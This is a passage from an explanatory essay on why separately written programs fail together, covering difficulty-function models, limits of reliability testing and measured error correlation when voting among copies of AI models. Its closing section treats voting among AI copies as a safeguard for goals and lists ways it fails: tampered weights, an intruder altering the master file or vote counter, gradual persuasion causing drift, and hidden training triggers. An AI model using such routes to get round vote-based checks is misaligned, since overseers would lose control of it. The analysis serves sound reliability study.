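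The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs, from 15 problems, and found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying flaw. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had made the same error. They judged how squares on a grid were connected by using totals, such as the grid's size, instead of looking at the layout. Another 254 programs ran out of time because they repeated a step that a direct formula could have replaced. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models never made that mistake.

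Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a favourable case for independence, because the specifications are precise and each problem has only one correct answer. They left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost, and the result may differ for those. Sha's question of where to spend the effort also arises here, because the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of the problems completely, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. They therefore advise anyone considering several versions to measure the strongest single model first.

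## Why separately written programs fail together: the probability models

Knight and Leveson's students and Ron and colleagues' coding agents wrote their programs separately, yet the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, had already explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, programs will tend to fail together even when their authors have had no contact.

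### The difficulty of an input

If a large population of programmers each wrote the same program from one specification, some proportion of the programs would fail on any given input x. Eckhardt and Lee wrote this proportion as θ(x), and later researchers called it the difficulty function. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most inputs caused no failures, but eight of the 27 versions failed on each of two inputs, which suggests a difficulty of about 0.3 for those two.

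Suppose a project draws its versions at random from this population, and inputs arrive at random with the frequencies they have in normal use. A single version then fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty of the inputs. For one particular x, drawing one version has no effect on drawing another, so two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

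P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, two separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

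Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result in terms of what an observer knows. An observer who sees the first version fail, without knowing the input, learns that the input is probably a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail too. If the observer already knows the input, the first failure gives no information about the second version. They add that real projects probably could not meet this strict definition of separate development. Real versions may therefore fail together even more often.

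How often programs fail does not determine how independent their failures are. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, close to the 25% that independence predicts. Failures in good software are rarer but usually much further from independent, because nearly all inputs are easy and a few are much harder than the average.

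### A worked example

Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. If their failures were independent, that probability would be 1 in a million. Once one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

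For a majority vote among three versions, the formula for triple modular redundancy applies to each input separately, with θ in place of p:

P(vote fails) = E[3θ² − 2θ³].

On a hard input this comes to 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028. Hard inputs make up 1% of the total, so the vote fails 280 times in a million. If the versions failed independently, it would fail about 3 times in a million. The vote therefore makes failure 3.6 times less likely than with one version, while independent failures would make it more than 300 times less likely.

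The table extends the calculation to other patterns of difficulty. Its last three columns show failures per million inputs, and a single version fails 1,000 times per million in every row.

| Difficulty of the hard inputs | Share of inputs that are hard | One version | Vote among three | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | All of them | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 280 | 86 |
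| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,138 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An engineer who had measured only the failure rate of single versions could not tell which row applied. Voting among independent hardware units makes things worse only if each unit fails more than half the time, but voting among software versions can make things worse even when each version fails on one input in 1,000, if most programmers get the hard inputs wrong. Eckhardt and Lee proved that if no input has a difficulty above 0.5, voting reduces the average failure rate or leaves it unchanged.

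### Identical copies gain nothing

The last row of the table, where θ is always 0 or 1, is the case of identical copies. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, so either every copy fails on x or none does. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, both θ² and θ³ equal θ, and

3θ² − 2θ³ = 3θ − 2θ = θ.

If all copies fail on the same inputs, the vote fails exactly as often as one copy, however many copies there are. For a given average failure rate, this pattern also has the largest possible variance in failure probability across inputs. It corresponds to β = 1 in the beta-factor model.

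The result assumes that every copy is in the same state and receives the same input. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software on machines that were not exactly synchronized. Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of operating records in which this arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them needed a combination of internal conditions that did not arise on both machines.

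A small deliberate change to the input sometimes has the same effect. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment on slightly altered versions of the inputs that had made them fail. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The method works when the failing inputs are scattered. It would not have saved Ariane 501, where each inertial unit had its own sensors but both measured a velocity too high for their software to handle.

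### How many versions a target requires

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real projects, so they calculated the effects of several patterns that they considered plausible or instructive. In their main example, all programs handle the same 98.98% of inputs correctly, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. Majority voting among five versions makes failure roughly 100 times less likely, whereas it would be more than 100,000 times less likely if the versions failed independently. Reducing the failure rate below 1 in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

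Adding versions stops helping if half or more of the population of possible versions would fail on some inputs. In one example, the failure rate cannot fall below 5 in a million, however many versions vote. In another, seven versions work best, and adding more makes the system fail more often, though still less often than a single version. Extra votes reduce failures on inputs that most programmers get right but increase them on inputs that most get wrong. After seven versions, the small remaining gain on the first kind no longer offsets the loss on the second.

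All of these figures are averages, so a particular set of versions may do much better or worse. Nobody can calculate θ for a new project, because that would take many separately written versions of the same program. The model therefore explains why coincident failures are common, but it can't predict how often two particular programs will fail together.

### Difficulty that comes from the problem

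Some inputs are harder than others partly because of human misunderstanding. Another reason is the OR operations that Bishop noticed in the anti-missile specification, which hide a wrong intermediate value on the same inputs in every version, even if the programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

Let P₀ be the proportion of inputs on which such a mistake can show, and let two versions get an intermediate value wrong independently, with probabilities a and b. Their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀, and they visibly fail together with probability abP₀. Dividing that by the product of the two visible rates gives

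abP₀ ÷ (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀.

If mistakes can cause failures on only 1% of inputs, the versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. Setting a and b to 0.1 gives the earlier worked example, in which each version fails once in 1,000 inputs and both fail together once in 10,000. The ratio does not depend on a or b, so more careful programming would reduce failures without making them more independent.

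Bishop found this effect while studying early versions of programs from the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Researchers could switch individual faults on and off and measure how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs caused joint failures far more often than independence predicts. Bishop traced most of these to problems in the requirements, and others to masking of this kind. Other pairs caused joint failures far less often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee's formula does not allow this on average.

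### Versions made by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population of programmers, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method of development, with its own programming language, for example, or its own way of testing. If method A has the difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, then

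P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, zero if difficulty under the two methods is unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

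For example, suppose that under method A the difficulty is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, and under method B it is 0.1 on a different 1% and zero elsewhere. A version made by A and one made by B never fail together, whereas they would do so once in a million inputs if their failures were independent. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard under B, the two versions fail together 50 times in a million, half as often as two versions both made by A. Using two equally good methods is therefore worthwhile even when the covariance is positive.

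Doing better than independence requires much more. In this example, fewer than 1 in 100 of the inputs that are hard under A must also be hard under B, because 1 in 100 is the overlap expected if the two sets of hard inputs were unrelated. Inputs that are hard under one method must therefore be less likely than average to be hard under the other, and a project has to know this in advance. Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers seldom know their methods' weaknesses in this form. At best they know which mistakes a method tends to produce, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

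The reactor programs contained faults that can produce such a pattern. Two versions each had a fault in the same function, which output 0 or 1. One version always gave 1 when it failed, and the other always gave 0. Only one of those answers can be wrong for any given input, so the two versions never failed together in that function. Nobody had planned this, and a project that wanted this effect would have to make each team err in a chosen direction.

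Littlewood and Miller also calculated the correlation for two sets of existing programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, though Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also took 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other, far more than a real project would have.

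A project also has to weigh how different two methods are against how reliable their programs are. If method B's programs tend to fail on different inputs from method A's but are much less reliable, a version from each may fail together more often than two versions from A. But two mediocre methods whose programs tend to fail on very different inputs can make a better pair than the two best methods.

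Most of these results concern systems in which one correct version is enough, such as a reactor protection system that shuts the plant down if either of two channels signals a shutdown. For those systems, Littlewood and Miller proved that a project choosing among otherwise equal methods should use all of them and spread the versions as evenly as possible. For example, five versions built with three methods should be split AABBC rather than AAABC.

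For a majority vote among three versions, they found no such simple rule, and mixing methods can make the vote worse. Suppose X, Y and Z are three rare kinds of input, each making up 5 in 10,000 inputs. Versions made by method A always fail on X and Y, those made by method B on Y and Z, and those made by method C on X and Z. Each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, and so does a vote among three versions made by method A. With one version from each method, two of the three are wrong on every X, Y and Z input, so the vote fails on 1.5 inputs in 1,000.

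### What testing cannot establish

The models can't give the probability that two particular versions fail together, so engineers have to measure it. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long that would take for a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing many units at once shortens the wait for the first failure in proportion to the number of units.

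| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The airliner target of 1 in a billion per hour is ten times less strict, so its test times are one-tenth as long. But a single failure is weak evidence. Testers would have to wait for three failures to have only a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1% chance of accepting one ten times worse. With 10,000 units, that would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford to test more than about ten such systems.

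Testing still takes too long if engineers correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% of inputs over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach the airliner target after about 17 faults were removed, but finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases. For a slow system that processes one input a minute, those tests would take 42 years even if they ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation. Most control programs process thousands of inputs an hour, and their tests would take far longer.

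Three versions of a program might each fail once in a million runs, a rate that testing can confirm. If the system runs them once a second and takes a vote, and the versions fail independently, it has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from the versions' separate failure rates only that the chance is between zero and about 1 in 100.

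To narrow the range, the engineer needs the probability that each pair of versions fails together. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair's probability can exceed the system's failure rate. For the system to meet a target of 1 in a billion, every pair must meet it too, and confirming this for one pair takes as long as testing the whole system.

A long test without coincident failures can be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record about nine failures of each version and no coincident ones. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and that the system would fail 3 times in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

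Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's have to use fairly unreliable programs, because more reliable ones would produce no coincident failures to study. These experiments can show that versions fail together at those failure rates, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that extremely reliable versions fail independently. The same objection applies to any formula that estimates coincident failures from easily measured quantities, because researchers could check it only on unreliable programs and would have to extrapolate to extremely reliable ones.

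### Replies to the testing argument

Many systems have less demanding targets. British engineers required the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the reactor needed it. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 46,000 such occasions without a failure would establish this with 99% confidence. The British regulator eventually accepted a target of 1 in 1,000, which would need only 4,600. Littlewood and colleagues report that the engineers completed a test of this kind. Such a test treats the whole system as one unit, so it requires no assumptions about independence.

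Separate versions may also provide reliability that nobody can measure. If either of two channels can shut a plant down, replacing one of two identical programs with a different one can't increase the probability that both fail. Littlewood and colleagues also cite an analysis of FAA records that tentatively put the failure rates of some flight software between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million per hour, so software can become very reliable even if testing could not have shown it beforehand. This is a good argument for using separate versions as insurance, especially where the budget allows it. It does not address Butler and Finelli's question of what an engineer can demonstrate before a system enters service. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, adds only limited confidence. Littlewood and colleagues cite Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability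 for Software-Based Systems* (1993) for the point that a short period of correct operation adds very little to an engineer's existing confidence that a system will work correctly far into the future.

The models do help regulators reject claims that are too optimistic. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and their maker multiplies the rates to claim that both fail together once in a million. If tests show that all the failures occur in one mode of operation, which accounts for 1% of demands, each version fails on a tenth of the demands in that mode. Even if they fail independently within it, they fail together on 1 demand in 10,000 overall. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators use this kind of calculation to limit what a maker may claim, because the versions probably also fail together more often than independence predicts within each mode.

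Butler and Finelli left one possibility open. They thought the only hope was a new formula that gave the system's failure rate without using the probability that two versions fail together. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* concerns a design that leads to such a formula, one that any engineer can work out with ordinary arithmetic. The design pairs a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The system can fail only if the complex program fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

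P(system fails) ≤ P(complex program fails) × P(simple program is imperfect).

The complex program's probability of failure can be multiplied by the simple program's probability of being imperfect because a program is either perfect or not, whatever the input. An input that is hard for the complex program does not make the simple one more likely to be imperfect. If tests show that the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the simple one is perfect, the system fails at most once in a million demands.

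The 99% figure is then the hard one to justify. Testing alone can't do that, so the figure has to rest on mathematical proof and the program's simplicity. A proof shows only that the program matches its specification, so a mistake in the specification could make both figures too optimistic. The approach also suits systems that either program can make safe, for example by shutting down a reactor, rather than aircraft in flight.

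## How much a vote among AI copies gains: measured error correlation

Copies of one AI model don't always give the same answer to the same question. A vote among them can therefore be more accurate than a single copy, unlike a vote among identical deterministic programs. The gain depends on how often the copies make the same mistake.

### What can differ between copies

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the computer running it picks one. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers its developer set by training. All copies have the same weights, so they have the same mistakes and gaps in what the model learned.

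The random choice of tokens, controlled by a setting called temperature, usually causes most of the variation between copies. At high temperatures the computer often picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Copies can also have different prompts or conversation histories, both of which are part of the model's input. Two computers can also round the same calculation differently.

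AI copies that receive the same prompt and make their random choices separately fit Eckhardt and Lee's model better than teams of programmers do, because the copies fail independently on any one question. For these copies, the difficulty θ(x) is the probability that one copy gets question x wrong.

### Why temperature zero still gives different texts

At temperature zero, every copy should produce the same text, and a voter could compare the texts bit for bit, as the Shuttle's computers compared their results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the texts differed. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens,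 New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

A server answers several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how its graphics processors (GPUs) divide up long sums, and so the order in which they add the numbers, which can change the results slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small change can affect which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

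*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation for why a model's output can vary between identical runs: parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab calls this incomplete, because a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same set of requests would also produce the same outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. The type of GPU also matters, because the software selects different calculation routines on different GPUs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

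Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points on a set of competition problems and 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared. In one case, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

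Exact comparison doesn't work when healthy copies can produce different texts. In the Feynman test, the most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000, so three copies would have had less than a one in four chance of including two identical texts. Both wordings were correct at the point where the copies split, since Queens is part of New York City. The AFTI/F-16 had the same problem when small timing differences made its healthy computers reject one another.

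A voter for AI answers therefore has to reduce each answer to something it can compare, such as a number, a letter, or a yes or no. For longer answers, a person or another model has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and can also be wrong.

An AI model can be made to repeat its output exactly, but it runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. When copies repeat each other exactly, a voter can again compare their outputs for an exact match, but the copies also make the same mistakes, so a vote can't correct them.

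### The effective number of voters

Correlation between copies reduces the value of each extra vote. Score each of N copies 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between any two. The variance of the total is Nσ² from the separate scores, plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that are wrong:

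Var(share wrong) = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N.

For M independent copies the variance would be σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

M is the effective number of voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts with an error correlation of ρ = 0.3, which count as about 2.6 independent attempts. As the number of attempts N grows, M approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, much as the gain from redundant hardware can't exceed 1/β in the beta-factor model.

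| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

For copies of one model, the error correlation ρ depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If θ is the model's error rate on a given question and p is its average error rate across all questions, then ρ = Var(θ) ÷ (p(1 − p)). It is 0 if all questions are equally hard and 1 if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong.

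The effective number of voters describes the variance of the vote and does not by itself give the majority's error rate. For example, suppose model A is wrong 44% of the time on 5 of every 11 questions and never wrong on the others. Model B is always wrong on about 7% of questions and wrong 14% of the time on the rest. Both models have an average error rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.3, so the formula gives them the same effective number.

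| | One copy wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a very large number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Model A | 20% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Model B | 20% | 11.9% | 7% |

With three copies, voting helps model B far more than model A. With very many copies, A's majority is always right, because A never gets a question wrong more than half the time, but B's majority still fails on the 7% of questions that every copy gets wrong.

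### Repeated attempts at competition mathematics

Nitarach tested voting in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize, a contest with 50 very hard problems and a five-hour limit on a single GPU. The main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, made up to eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1.0 and could write and run Python code. The system then weighted the vote toward attempts in which the model was more certain of its tokens. Over 21 runs, this baseline solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

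Nitarach expected attempts that used different strategies to share fewer mistakes, and wrote prompts telling the model to try small cases first, work backwards or classify the problem before solving it. Three mixtures of these prompts with the original one scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight attempts used one of the new strategies, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. A prompt to write code first scored 41, but 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

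The mixtures all scored within one standard deviation of the baseline, which shows only that mixing prompts produced no detectable gain. Nitarach nevertheless concludes that more variety in the prompts makes the results worse, and argues that the random choice of tokens already varied the attempts and that the new prompts were weaker than the original. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should have left more room for varied prompts to help, but an equal mixture scored 36 at that temperature, compared with 38 for the original prompt alone.

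Nitarach also reports negative correlations between attempts on all 19 problems where a calculation was possible, and takes this as evidence that different prompts had no shared errors left to remove. But the formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, because it compares the share of pairs in which both attempts are right with the square of the share of single attempts that are right, and takes both shares from the same N attempts. That is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, the values in the paper. The formula also measures correlation within one problem at a time, whereas the correlation that weakens a vote comes from differences between problems.

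Changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. With eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average, about eight fewer than the larger model. With 32 attempts it solved 26, because each attempt had less time.

The study doesn't show how much voting gained. Nitarach puts the larger model's accuracy per attempt at 69%, or about 34 problems. This figure seems to have been calculated backwards from the score, since a majority vote among eight independent attempts at that accuracy would solve 39.4 problems, almost exactly the observed average.

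The contest's organizers found that 20 attempts by the same model included a correct answer on about 45 of the 50 problems. Part of the difference from 39.3 comes from using 20 attempts instead of eight. In other cases, a wrong answer probably got more votes than the right one. When there are many possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. Scattered mistakes therefore do little harm, but a wrong answer shared by several attempts can win the vote.

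### When voting over one model's answers helps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, measured the gain directly, using small open models with three to eight billion weights. Averaged over four tests, the models answered 48.6% of questions correctly with a single step-by-step attempt and 53.2% with a majority vote over several such attempts. Voting added nearly 7 percentage points on school mathematics and on general knowledge, where a single attempt was right 74% and 62% of the time, respectively. It added less than 1 point on a set of competition problems, where a single attempt was right only 12% of the time.

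Yang and colleagues also built an alternative to majority voting. A separate model finds the steps at which the attempts' reasoning diverges and judges which branch is better supported. They trained it to ignore how many attempts took each branch. Across four systems in which several AI agents work together, this method scored about 3 points higher on average than a majority vote. It helped most on questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. A majority vote gets all of these questions wrong, while the new method got 65% of them right in school mathematics and 82% in the competition set.

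In a different test, a vote among copies gained almost nothing. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. The items were factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, giving 174,384 votes in total. Taking the majority of three runs of one model reduced the average loss, a weighted sum of false approvals and false rejections, by only 0.001.

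Li and Hai express correlation through a hidden score. Each voter's score is part shared and part its own, and the voter approves if the score falls below a cutoff:

score = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part).

Both parts vary randomly on the same scale. For runs of one model, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. The median is imprecise because many estimates reached the method's limits.

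The length of the answers probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Li and Hai's models gave one-word verdicts, so a model that strongly favoured "approve" gave the same answer almost every time. Yang and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning, so repeated attempts could diverge at many points. When Li and Hai had five of their models reason before judging the factual claims, the correlation between runs of one model fell from 1.00 to about 0.80. The 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 0.98, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

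### What different models add

Pairs of open models from different families had an average hidden-score correlation of about 0.6 in Li and Hai's study, lower than for runs of one model but far from zero. If every voter is right with probability p above one half, the error rate of a majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

as the number of voters grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 means that even an unlimited number would be wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. Across most of the pairs that Li and Hai measured, between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error would remain.

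This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, while the formula for effective voters uses the correlation between actual errors. For two voters who are each right 80% of the time, a hidden-score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. Any number of such voters would therefore count as at most 2.7 independent ones.

In practice, moving from 3 different models to 25 still reduced the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 in three of the four tasks. It increased the loss by about 0.03 in checking mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than guessing.

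Li and Hai also tried requiring more or fewer approvals than a simple majority, depending on whether wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting an item was worse. Choosing the threshold this way reduced the loss by about 20% for groups that included different models, but by only 2% for groups of three runs of one model, because the threshold hardly matters when all three voters nearly always agree.

Under their model, unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence than an eight-to-one vote. This can happen when voters make the same mistake more often on bad items than on good ones, because unanimity may then be a sign of a shared error.

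Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Their largest datasets covered 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

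Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. But whatever the reason, if the models choose the same wrong option, it wins the vote.

More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from the same company also agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Models with the same basic design agreed about 8 points more often on Hugging Face. Li and Hai, who compared far fewer pairs and used a different measure, found no clear effect of belonging to the same family.

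Two models with different names may be the same model. On Helm, a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also affect a model that grades others' answers. When Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Several judges overrated models from their own company the most. A judge that replaces a majority vote, like the one Yang and colleagues trained, could have the same weakness.

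*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

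The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 percentage points better than their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote also gave the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, the same weight as the strongest. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. But anyone with a similar set of test questions could have found the best model, which alone answered 19 more of the 305 questions correctly than the vote did.

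## Which faults a vote among identical AI copies can catch

Some people who study the long-term future think copies of an AI system could protect both its goals and the accuracy of its answers. Many copies would run at once, check one another and outvote any copy whose goals had changed. Flight computers work in much the same way, and in both cases the copies may go wrong together.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the strongest grounds for expecting this to work. In *AGI and lock-in*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can store complex values, error correction can keep the stored version exact, and copies in many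 places can survive a large accident. Human institutions change when new leaders replace the old ones, but a digital system can keep running from the same file. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt such an institution.

Suppose an institution keeps its goals in ten files at ten sites, and each site has a 1% chance per year of losing or corrupting its file. Once a year, the sites compare files and replace any bad ones. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all ten files go bad in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion, and the chance of losing the goals over a trillion years is about 1 in 100 million. But a catastrophe or an intelligent attacker could strike every site at once. If that happened once in a million years on average, the goals would last about a million years, however many sites there were.

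Defenders of the idea have extended it from the stored file to the running system, which would carry enough error-correcting code to avoid corruption until the end of the universe. Such code protects bits, but an AI model's behaviour also depends on what it reads, what has happened since it started, and how it applies an old goal in circumstances its makers did not foresee. The proposal therefore needs running copies that vote on decisions, and how much the vote helps depends on the type of fault.

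| Fault | Flight-computer counterpart | Effect of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights or tampering in one copy | A broken solder joint in one Shuttle computer | Masks the fault |
| Drift caused by one copy's history | Integrators that diverged on the AFTI/F-16 | Masks it until most copies have drifted |
| Sampling error | A bit flipped by radiation | Masks it if most copies would answer correctly |
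| Inconsistent inputs | The cracked diode before STS-124 | May split or exclude healthy copies |
| An input that misleads every copy | Data from the 777's faulty accelerometer | Endorses the error |
| A flaw or hidden trigger from training | The 787's 248-day counter | Misses the fault, then endorses the error |
| A shared response to a new situation | Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 | Endorses the error |

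### Faults that begin in one copy

If a disk error or an intruder changes the weights of one copy in five, the other four outvote it. But the vote reveals the change only when it alters an answer, just as a corrupted register in a Shuttle computer went undetected until the program used it. Operators can find a changed file sooner by comparing its hash with the original's. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly differ if any part of the file differs. The check takes little computation, but it covers only the stored file, so the vote is still useful against a fault in the processor that runs the model.

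Both defences assume that the intruder reaches only one copy. Operators usually load all the copies from one master file and run them with the same software. An intruder who alters that file, or the program that counts the votes, does not have to outvote the other copies.

Copies with identical weights can also have different histories. A person might spend a week gradually talking one copy into an unusual view of its task, while the other copies keep the original view and outvote it. Suppose each copy has an independent 2% chance per day of drifting this way. If the operator resets all five copies every day, three or more will have drifted on about one day in 13,000. Without resets, each copy is more likely than not to have drifted after 35 days. If the copies drift in the same direction, the majority will probably have changed by then, and the vote will exclude the copies that still hold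 the original view. Redundant hardware has the same problem when it runs too long without repair.

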